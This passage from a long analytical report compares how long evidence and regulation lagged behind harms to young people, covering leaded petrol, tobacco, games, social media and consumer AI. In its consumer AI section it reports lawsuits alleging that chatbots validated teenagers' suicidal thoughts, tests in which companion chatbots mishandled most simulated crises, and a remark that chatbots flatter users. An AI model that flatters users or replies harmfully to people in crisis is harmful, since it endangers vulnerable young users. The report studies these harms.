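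Other governments followed quickly, before Australia had any results. The European Parliament had called for age limits in November 2025. By June 2026, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey were advancing similar legislation, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

### Australia's first results

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published its first figures in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 percent in December to 42.1 percent in March. The share who used social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, since many sites let people watch without logging in. Most children who had an account before the ban had kept it or opened another. The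 regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating five platforms. It found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, according to Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*.

Independent researchers found even less change. A team at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and three months after it. More than 85 percent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent of adolescents said they had used a fake account, and up to 29 percent had borrowed someone else's. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover.

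That last rise is a reason not to write off the ban completely. If use would also have risen among younger teenagers without the ban, keeping it steady was a small success that a before-and-after comparison doesn't show. But 16-year-olds differ from 12-year-olds in many ways, so they are an imperfect comparison group.

A smaller study compared 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 with a group surveyed in February 2024. Of the 136, 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or opened at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Daily use was about the same in both groups, though a sample of this size would reveal only a large change. Meta says the ban affected 1.5 million teenage accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, but account closures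 are a poor measure of lower use because teenagers can open new accounts.

None of this shows whether the ban helps children's mental health. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by University of New South Wales researchers to find out by surveying young adolescents four times. In principle, the ban is the natural experiment that the field has lacked.

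Weak enforcement may spoil the under-16 ban as a test of social media's effects, as it did with Belgium's ban on loot boxes. The more favourable trials suggest that leaving social media improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations. If that is right but the ban led only 4.4 percent of under-16s to leave, the average child's wellbeing would improve by about 0.009 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need some 200,000 children in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that. Following the same children over time would reduce the number needed, and children who merely cut down may benefit too, but a finding of no effect would still be better evidence about enforcement than about social media.

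### The trials of 2026

American courts ruled on whether social media had caused harm before scientists had agreed on the question. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta is appealing (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

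The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. An 18-year-old and a 16-year-old blamed features such as endless scrolling for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled with the older plaintiff during jury selection, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Snap settled with both plaintiffs in early November, Reuters reported in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

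The states won far more. Their attorneys general began investigating Meta after the 2021 leaks, and 29 states sued in 2023. In August 2026, about a week into the trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle 47 states' claims (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The changes to the products may matter more than the money. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta will limit under-18s to two hours a day on its apps, shut them out between midnight and 6 a.m., hide "likes" from them and offer them a feed not personalised by an algorithm. Chinese children could get round similar limits on games by using adults' accounts, so the effect of Meta's limits will depend on how well it checks ages. The settlement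 binds only Meta, and a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can move to TikTok.

Like the Roblox lawsuits, these cases reveal little about the average teenager. They have contributed more by forcing documents such as the Project Mercury results into public view.

### The dates, read two ways

| Date | For those who see harm to average mental health | For those who find the evidence insufficient |
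|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 2006 for social networks; about 2012 for constant use on smartphones | The same |
| Warning | 2011 at the latest, when the American Academy of Pediatrics warns of "Facebook depression" | The same |
| Evidence | 2018 at the latest, with Twenge's analysis; 2022 for a design that can show cause, with Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, mostly on over-18s | None yet |
| Acceptance | None; the surgeon general warns of risk in 2023 | None; the National Academies find the evidence short of it in 2024 |
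| Rule | 2025, with Britain's child safety duties in July and Australia's age limit in December | The same |
| Effect | Slightly fewer Australian under-16s use social media in 2026; no effect on mental health shown | The same |

The lags follow from these dates.

| Evidence that counts | Evidence lag from 2006 | Evidence lag from 2012 | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenge's analysis (2018) | 12 years | 6 years | 7 years |
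| The college study (2022) | 16 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Nothing so far | 20 years and rising | 14 years and rising | Negative, because the rules came first |

If Britain's design code counts as the first rule, the response lag after Twenge's analysis shortens to 3 years. The last row does not apply to direct harms, for which a comparison group matters less. Meta had measured sexual approaches to 13- to 15-year-olds by 2021, and Britain's duties took effect four years later.

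## Consumer AI: where the clock stands in December 2026

About half of young Americans had tried generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, within a year of ChatGPT's release. According to the Center for Digital Thriving's *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* (2024), 51 percent of 1,274 people aged 14 to 22 had used it by October and November 2023, with a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points. The share did not differ significantly between teenagers and young adults, so the adoption date is 2023 for both groups.

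Much of this early use was infrequent. Only 15 percent used generative AI at least weekly, and 17 percent had used it just once or twice. Weekly use among teenagers has still not reached half, so dating adoption by weekly use would put it at least three years later. Among younger children, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36 percent of 9-year-olds and 55 percent of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13.

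The spread of AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, is much harder to date. In a 2025 survey by the campaign group Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American adolescents had used one (cited in Kong, 2026, *Child Safety in Generative AI*). In Pew's survey that autumn, only 16 percent of teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17, and NPR reports that nearly two thirds of them used chatbots for company or comfort as well as for schoolwork. Depending on the survey question, emotional use of AI either reached half of young people by 2025 or 2026 or is still far from doing so.

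### 19 percent or 2.7 percent

Surveys differ just as widely on how many young people turn to AI for mental health help, with one estimate about seven times another. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2 percent of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7 percent of 24,132 English pupils had used AI for mental health support.

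Age explains part of the gap. The English pupils were 14 on average, while about 40 percent of the American sample, after weighting, was aged 18 to 21. Among the Americans, 10 percent of those aged 12 to 14 had asked for advice (23 of 229), compared with 19 percent of those aged 15 to 17 (83 of 448) and 24.1 percent of those aged 18 to 21. With the English mix of ages, the American figure would have been about 14 percent.

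The English pupils also answered earlier than the Americans, between February and May 2025 rather than in November. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (2025) found 13.1 percent use in a similar survey that the same American team ran in February and March 2025, though the later paper dates that survey to 2024. If use was lower than in November by the same proportion at every age, the 14 percent would have been about 9 percent in early 2025, still more than three times the English figure.

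Most of the remaining gap between the American and English figures probably comes from the questions. The Americans were asked whether they had ever sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The English pupils chose the places where they had found mental health support in the past year from a list that included AI, websites and specialist services. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" He would probably answer yes to the American question, but he might not tick AI on the English list.

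The samples also differ. The English schools were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the researchers did not choose them at random. Only 58.4 percent of the Americans whom McBain and colleagues invited took part.

Two other surveys produced figures closer to the American one. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* covers 39,761 Ontario pupils. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) covers 2,020 of its own students, presumably mostly over 18.

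| Survey | Who answered | What the question counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | English pupils, mostly 11–18 | AI as a source of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
| Pew Research Center | Americans, 13–17 | Ever had emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | Americans, 12–21 | Ever asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
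| University of Ottawa | Ontario pupils, grades 4–12 | Turned to a chatbot about feelings or relationships | 21% |
| University of Bath | University students | Used AI for mental health support in the past six months | 25% |

The best evidence of a trend comes from the two American surveys, because the same team asked nearly the same question in both. The share who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose by almost half in about nine months. Parents and doctors would have missed much of this, because 63.3 percent of these users had told nobody and 16.4 percent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician.

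### Deaths, crises and simulated teenagers

In 2024 a 14-year-old American boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about self-harm, according to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026).

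Like the Roblox lawsuits, such cases can show what happened to one child but not how common the harm is. Most American teenagers use chatbots, so even if chatbots had no effect, most teenagers who die by suicide would have used one. A chatbot's replies to a child in danger therefore matter more than the fact that the child used it.

Company figures have a similar weakness. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate covers all ages, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. It also doesn't show whether ChatGPT helps or harms them. In a 2023 CDC survey that McBain and colleagues cite, a fifth of American high school students had considered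 attempting suicide, so any service with this many users will have some who are in crisis.

Researchers can test chatbots' replies directly by posing as teenagers. In one set of tests that Saha and colleagues describe, companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80 percent of simulated crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use, and pointed the supposed teenager to help in only 10 percent. Another team tested software meant to catch risky conversations between young people and AI, and even the best system missed about a third of them. Kong tested three of Meta's filters on 65 unsafe school-related requests, mostly about cheating, and each filter missed about half.

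These tests are quick and can expose a dangerous reply before a child receives it. However, they only measure how a chatbot responds to a script on the day of the test. Companies may have fixed the fault since then, and nobody knows how often real teenagers have conversations like the scripted ones.

### 1,331 reported incidents

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports of AI harming someone under 18 or plausibly putting them at risk. Most came from the OECD's incident monitor. Two researchers independently assigned each incident a type of harm to the child, a type of harm to society and one main cause.

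The largest group, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and identity. It included 316 cases of sexualisation, such as fake nude images, and 131 of sexual exploitation. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Reports of 112 incidents gave too little detail to classify the harm to the child.

On a random sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the cause, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Their agreement on whether to flag an incident as a plausible worst case instead of a confirmed harm was 0.58 on a similar scale, so that distinction is the least reliable part of the data.

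The collection also covers much more than chatbots. In one incident, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The incidents closest to the worry about AI companions are the 146 that the researchers blamed mainly on excessive trust or misleadingly humanlike design. Of those, 49 involved psychological harm, but that count understates the worst outcomes because the researchers classified the Character.AI death as physical harm.

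Jiao and colleagues warn that their figures measure how often journalists, courts and regulators report a harm, not how often it happens. Reports rose sharply after 2022, but so did the number of children using AI and the number of journalists writing about it. A child who slowly withdraws from friends is unlikely to appear in any of these databases. Sexualisation may therefore lead the list because it leaves images and police files, so its rank is weak evidence that it is more common than dependence.

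### Do companions make people lonelier?

Surveys link emotional use of AI to distress. In the English data, the odds of using AI for support were 46 percent higher for each additional standard deviation of depression and anxiety, and 39 percent higher for pupils who had ever self-harmed. These figures account for ethnicity, bullying, loneliness and several other factors. The Ontario study and the JED survey found similar patterns.

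An adjusted link of this kind counted as first evidence of harm from loot boxes, but it should not count here, because hardly anyone looks for mental health support without feeling distressed, whereas people can buy loot boxes without having a gambling problem. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link might run in both directions.

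The strongest study of the question so far, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* in *Psychological Science*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. That effect did not appear on a broader, more stable measure of social connection, which showed only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. This is weak evidence of harm because the result depends on the choice of measure, and teenagers may respond differently from adults.

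Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But this trial also falls short of showing that chatbot use caused harm. Participants chose how long to talk, so the heaviest users may have been lonelier for other reasons, and no group went without a chatbot.

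Many young people report benefits. Among the Americans who had asked for mental health advice, 91.7 percent found it at least somewhat helpful, compared with 55.9 percent of the English users. Much of that gap may arise because the English pupils could choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful", as 31.4 percent did, while the American survey had no neutral option. McBain and colleagues add that chatbots tend to flatter, so people may like advice that is not good. In another survey, Myers and colleagues found that 65 percent of adolescents believed AI had helped them or a friend, and 9 percent reported harmful experiences with chatbots.

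Most of these young people use AI in addition to other help. In England, 92.1 percent of the 662 who used AI for support had also found support elsewhere, and 46.1 percent had used formal services such as health care. The 52 who relied on AI alone may be the pupils most in need of attention, because no adult or service knows about them. There is also little sign that young people in general crave AI. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 11 percent of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot". When it asked young people to name the one platform they couldn't live without, 4 percent chose ChatGPT.

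### What trials of AI tutors found within a term

Schools have learned much more about how AI affects learning, because they already give tests and can let one class use a tool before another. Bastani and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, and published it in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than classmates who had no chatbot, but 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss.

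Randomised trials published in 2026 gave mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress and would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online teaching service, with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

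In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. University students are mostly over 18, so this result may not apply to schoolchildren.

The trials don't support a single verdict on AI tutors. The Sierra Leone lessons had a teacher in charge, and Google was reporting on its own product. The Tennessee result mostly reflects pupils ignoring the tutor, much as Australia's early figures mostly reflect teenagers ignoring the ban. But each trial could detect a gain or a loss soon after the teaching ended. Nothing comparable exists for AI companions. Schools keep no yearly record of loneliness, and teachers don't decide who gets a companion.

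### Rules for companion chatbots

Regulators warned about AI companions early. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check. The order applied to one company and, like Britain's first measures on social media, relied on privacy law, so its date marks a warning about AI companions rather than the introduction of rules for them.

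In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children. The commission used its power to study an industry, so the orders did not change what companies may do.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243 followed on 1 January 2026 and requires a similar procedure. For users they know to be minors, companies must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and give a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

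The California law also requires companies, from July 2027, to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will produce the first public series of these figures, but the law does not require a breakdown by age. A rise in referrals could also come from more users or better detection, so the count will be hard to interpret without the number of users.

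Companies have set limits of their own. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and two months later Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Such limits work only if the company knows a user's age, and enough 9-year-olds use chatbots to show that stating a minimum age achieves little. It is also unclear how well the safeguards work. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18 and found that most of the protections were only proposals. Researchers had built few and evaluated fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical accuracy instead of whether children were safer.

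### Fake nude images: the finished lag

Fake nude images are one harm from consumer AI that has already led to a binding rule. In 2023, in one of the first widely reported school cases, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. An EU ban on such apps and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so the response lag is three years.

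It was clear without a comparison group that the images harmed the girls, so the evidence date is the year of the cases. Adoption also matters less than it does for chatbots, because one classmate with a phone was enough to harm many girls who never used the app. No setting on a victim's own account could have protected her, so Jiao and colleagues want controls on what image generators will produce.

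Three years is quick compared with the other products in this history, but there were more victims in that time. Saha and colleagues report that in 2025 Spanish police investigated a 17-year-old suspected of making and selling fake nude images of 16 classmates. The United States acted on the images after two years, when the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent. The EU ban goes further by targeting the apps, but it is only days old, so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

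### The six dates, three of them open for mental health

| Date | Emotional use and mental health | Learning | Fake nude images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 2023 for any use of generative AI; disputed for emotional use | 2025 for schoolwork, when Pew finds 54 percent of teenagers using chatbots for it | Does not apply, because victims need not be users |
| Warning | 2023, Italy's order against Replika | 2023, when New York City's schools block ChatGPT over its effect on learning | 2023 at the latest |
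| Evidence | Open; adjusted links with distress, but no good sign of what causes what | 2024, a randomised experiment in Turkey | 2023, the Spanish school case |
| Acceptance | Open | Open | Not in dispute |
| Rule | 2025, New York's law on AI companions | Open; schools mostly set their own policies | 2025 in the United States, 2026 in the EU |
| Effect | Open | Open | Too early to tell |

The evidence lag for learning is minus 1 year because the Turkish experiment came before most teenagers were using chatbots for schoolwork. The experiment shows that one way of using AI can harm learning, but the later trials found gains from other ways of using it, so the experiment does not justify banning AI in schools.

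For mental health, the evidence lag has reached 3 years, counted from 2023, and is still growing. The response lag will be negative whenever the evidence arrives, because the response came in 2025. If a sound study of teenagers found harm in 2028, the evidence lag would be 5 years and the response lag minus 3 years. A reader who accepts the adjusted surveys of 2026 as evidence would put the evidence lag at 3 years and the response lag at minus 1 year.

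## The cases side by side: where the years went

Leaded petrol and cigarette advertising had each reached most Americans for about 40 years before researchers published credible evidence of harm to young people. For every later product, the evidence took less than half as long, unless harm from social media counts as still unproven. The table gives lags in years, with alternatives in brackets where researchers dispute a date or where it depends on a definition.

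| Case | Warning | Adoption | Evidence | Acceptance | Rule | Effect | Evidence lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1937 | 1979 (1975) | 1977 | 1973 | 1980 | 42 (38) | −6 (−2) |
| Tobacco marketing | 1964 or earlier | About 1940 | 1981 | 2008 | 1971 | 1973, disputed | About 40 | −10 |
| E-cigarettes | 2009 | 2019 (2015) | 2015 | 2016 (2018) | 2016 | 2020 | −4 (0) | 1 |
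| Violent games | 1993 or earlier | Not recorded | 2000s, disputed | 2015, for aggression only | None in the US | None shown | Unknown | None |
| Compulsive gaming | 2003 or earlier | Not recorded | None agreed | 2019, disputed | 2003 to 2019, by country | None shown | Unknown | −16 to 0, counted from 2019 |
| Strangers on Roblox | 2025 or earlier | Not recorded | Lawsuits only, 2025 | None | 2026 | Too early | Unknown | Under 1 |
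| Loot boxes | 2017 or earlier | 2018 | 2021 (2019) | None | 2018, Belgium | None shown | 3 (1) | −3 (−1) |
| Social media | 2011 or earlier | 2006 (2012) | 2018 (2022, or none yet) | None | 2025 (2021) | None shown on health | 12 (6 to 16, or over 20) | 7 (3, or negative) |
| AI, emotional use | 2023 | 2023, disputed | Open | Open | 2025 | Open | 3 and rising | Will be negative |
| AI, learning | 2023 | 2025 | 2024 | Open | Open | Open | −1 | Open |
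| AI, fake nude images | 2023 or earlier | Does not apply | 2023 | Not in dispute | 2025 (2026 in the EU) | Too early | Does not apply | 2 (3) |

The time from warning to rule is a better measure of how long children went unprotected than the response lag, which can be negative even after a long wait, as it was for leaded petrol. The time from warning to rule was 48 years for leaded petrol, at least 14 for social media, at least 7 for tobacco marketing, 7 for e-cigarettes and at least 1 for loot boxes. For AI companions it was about 2 years, from Italy's order against Replika to New York's law. A rule that comes quickly may still not work, as Belgium's loot box ban shows.

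### Which part of the delay was longest

A harm takes time to develop, and more time can pass before anyone measures it. Researchers then have to rule out other causes, and lawmakers have to act. These stages overlap, so any division of the years among them is rough.

For leaded petrol, a test like the one in the tooth study can show a loss of IQ only once a child reaches school age, about 7 years after birth. Researchers could therefore have started looking for the damage in about 1944, but federal money for the work arrived 26 years later, and the tooth study came 9 years after that. Together, these three periods make up the 42-year evidence lag.

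Joe Camel's success suggests that a tobacco marketing campaign can change what teenagers smoke within about 3 years. The federal survey that Lewit and colleagues used began questioning teenagers in 1966, about 23 years after an effect could have appeared. Their study came out in 1981, 15 years after the survey began.

| Case | Harm develops | Nobody measures it | Ruling out other causes | Evidence to law |
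|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | About 7 years | 26 years | 9 years | Rule came first |
| Tobacco marketing | About 3 years | 23 years | 15 years | Rule came first |
| E-cigarettes and later smoking | 6 months | None | 11 years so far | 1 year |
| Violent games | Unknown | About a decade | About 20 years so far | No US rule |
| Compulsive gaming | Normally a year, by the WHO's definition | Unclear | Still in dispute | Rules came first |
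| Strangers on Roblox | Short | Up to 19 years | Not needed | Under a year |
| Loot boxes | Unknown | About 1 year | 7 years so far | Rule came first in Belgium; 5 years so far in Britain |
| Social media | Unknown | None, because school surveys were running | 8 years so far | 3 to 7 years |
| AI, emotional use | Unknown | About 2 years | 1 year so far | Rule came first |
| AI, learning | One term | None | Hardly any, because researchers assigned the tool at random | No rule yet |
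| AI, fake nude images | Immediate | None | Not needed | 2 to 3 years |

In the two oldest cases, most of the delay came from nobody measuring the harm. The same is probably true of harm from strangers on Roblox. For vaping's link with smoking, violent games, compulsive gaming, loot boxes and social media, the longest part of the delay has been ruling out other causes, which is still going on. Lawmaking took longest only for fake nude images, where the harm was obvious. Chronic lung disease from vaping is the one concern for which the longest part is likely to be the time the harm takes to develop. It is too soon to say which part will be longest for emotional use of AI.

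In cases such as vaping and Joe Camel, existing surveys eliminated most of the delay before anyone measured the harm. Surveys do little, however, to rule out other causes. Twenge had decades of school survey data on depression, but researchers still disagree about what the data mean.

Natural experiments can settle such disagreements, but only after someone analyses them. Thomas's study of television and smoking appeared about 50 years after its data were collected, and the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges appeared 18 years after the site launched. Researchers studying learning with AI did not have to wait, because they could create their own comparison groups.

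Leaked documents sped up legal action more than they advanced the science. American states had a settlement with Meta five years after Frances Haugen's leak. Outside researchers did not learn of the Project Mercury trial until five years after Meta ran it.

A substitute can make a rule much easier to accept, but it has to suit the companies involved. Alcohol was available as a substitute for leaded petrol from the beginning. In the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* (2013), Kovarik recounts that Thomas Midgley, who later defended leaded petrol, drove to an engineers' meeting in October 1921 on a blend that was 30 percent alcohol. Midgley praised alcohol for burning cleanly and without knock, yet by 1925 he and his boss, Charles Kettering, were denying that any alternative to lead existed. American military tests in 1933 found a 20 percent alcohol blend almost exactly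 equal to leaded petrol, but the government never published the results. During the 1930s, 2,000 filling stations sold an alcohol blend, but it cost dealers an extra penny to handle, and its factory had closed by 1939.

Industry protected leaded petrol until General Motors needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters. Without the converters, the health rule would have faced a more united industry.

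The preface to the volume by Harremoës and colleagues says that a lack of political will delayed action even more than a lack of trusted information did. The table partly supports this, since governments in several cases acted before they had the evidence. But the two causes are hard to separate, because governments that don't fund research, as with lead, have little evidence to act on.

### How often suspicion proves right

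The table includes only products that somebody suspected of harming young people, so it cannot show how often such suspicions are correct. Harremoës and colleagues noticed a similar gap in their own collection, which contained only real hazards that governments had neglected. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

The Agency returned to the question in 2013. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books and articles for cases that critics had called overreactions and found 88. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met this test:

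- American limits on irradiated food
- a warning label on the sweetener saccharin
- a mass vaccination against swine flu
- a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned

The full list classifies 28 of the other cases as real risks and 32 as undecided. In 11 cases no government had acted. In 7 the critics had considered only one of several risks, and in 6 the problem was a trade-off between two risks.

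Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced is stronger than their evidence supports. Of the 32 cases they considered settled, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight, and the rest were real risks. If half of the 32 undecided cases also proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise to 20 out of 64, or nearly a third.

The definitions also favour their conclusion. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine, although fewer British parents vaccinated their children because of the scare. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests were not known to have suffered. None of the 88 cases concerns the effect of media or games on children's behaviour, so the list is a poor guide to social media or chatbots.

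The harm a false alarm does depends on the measure taken in response. The alarm over saccharin led to a warning label. In 1976 the American government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a flu strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the rate was far higher among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic.

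The closest thing to a base rate for how often such warnings prove valid comes from Allan Mazur of Syracuse University. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources* of his book of the same name, Mazur re-examined 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s. A generation later, 18 of the warnings had proved valid and 13 had not. That is 58 percent, but with only 31 cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 74 percent.

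True warnings more often began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than with a government official or a campaign group. They also tended to come when there was little other news about health threats. Heavy press coverage made a warning neither more nor less likely to be true. By these criteria the alarm over AI companions looks doubtful, because much of it came from lawsuits and campaigners during a period of constant news about AI. But according to the review, Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT fits the same description, and Carson was a writer, not a research scientist.

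Even the verdicts vary by source. The review calls a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner class it as undecided.

### Radio, comics and television

Concern about children's media has a long history. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred American children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Those who consumed more were more nervous, and slept and ate worse. By a loose standard of proof, radio's evidence lag would be about five years, since about nine in ten New York households owned a radio by 1936. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and laws restricting comics followed, but adolescent aggression persisted.

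Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that technology panics recur for reasons that have little to do with the technology. The public becomes worried, and politicians gain from taking up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no shared theory from the last technology to build on, so they start again with the simplest question, whether the new product harms children in general. Over the years they move on to which children are affected, what content matters, and which way the causation runs. By then a newer product has arrived and the cycle restarts.

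This helps explain why ruling out other causes takes so long in the table. Researchers spent years studying the average effects of violent games before turning to differences between players, and social media researchers then did much the same. Orben also describes the opposite danger, that a technology may become too embedded to control by the time its effects are clear, and so does not treat waiting for complete evidence as safe.

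Older people's unfamiliarity with a product may add to the alarm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young.

Repeated worry does not show that the worries were wrong, however. According to Orben, these panics ended because the public moved on to the next product, not because of evidence. Nobody established that radio dramas were harmless, and by Hansen and Tickner's standard they would count as undecided. A panic can also miss the real harm. Critics of television worried mainly about violence, while Thomas's study suggests that television led many people to smoke.

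The history of panics has been used to argue against regulation. In October 2021, six weeks after the first report on Haugen's documents, the American Action Forum's *Lessons from Past Technopanics for Current Social Media Debates* urged Congress not to rush. The think tank relied partly on Facebook's reply that Instagram had helped teenage girls on 11 of the 12 issues it had studied. The think tank could not have known that Meta had stopped Project Mercury the year before, which shows why a company's own summary is a poor basis for calling a fear exaggerated.

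### Mobile phones and brain cancer

Mobile phones became widespread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Germany's radiation protection office, the BfS. Users held them against their heads, which exposed the brain to radio waves. The European Environment Agency also warned about this exposure, but later evidence has mostly gone against its warning.

*Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* (Hardell, Carlberg and Gee, 2013) describes the research behind the warning. In 1999 Hardell's team in Sweden compared 209 people who had brain tumours with 425 who did not, and found no overall link with mobile phones. Its later studies, of patients diagnosed from 1997 to 2003, found one. People who had used a mobile phone for more than ten years on the side of the head where the tumour grew had 2.9 times the odds of glioma, a type of brain tumour, compared with non-users (95 percent confidence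 interval 1.8 to 4.7).

The Agency issued its warning in September 2007. In 2011 the WHO's cancer agency classed the radio waves from phones as a "possible" cause of cancer. The chapter calls for immediate precautions. Its third author, David Gee, had initiated the Agency's volume of late lessons.

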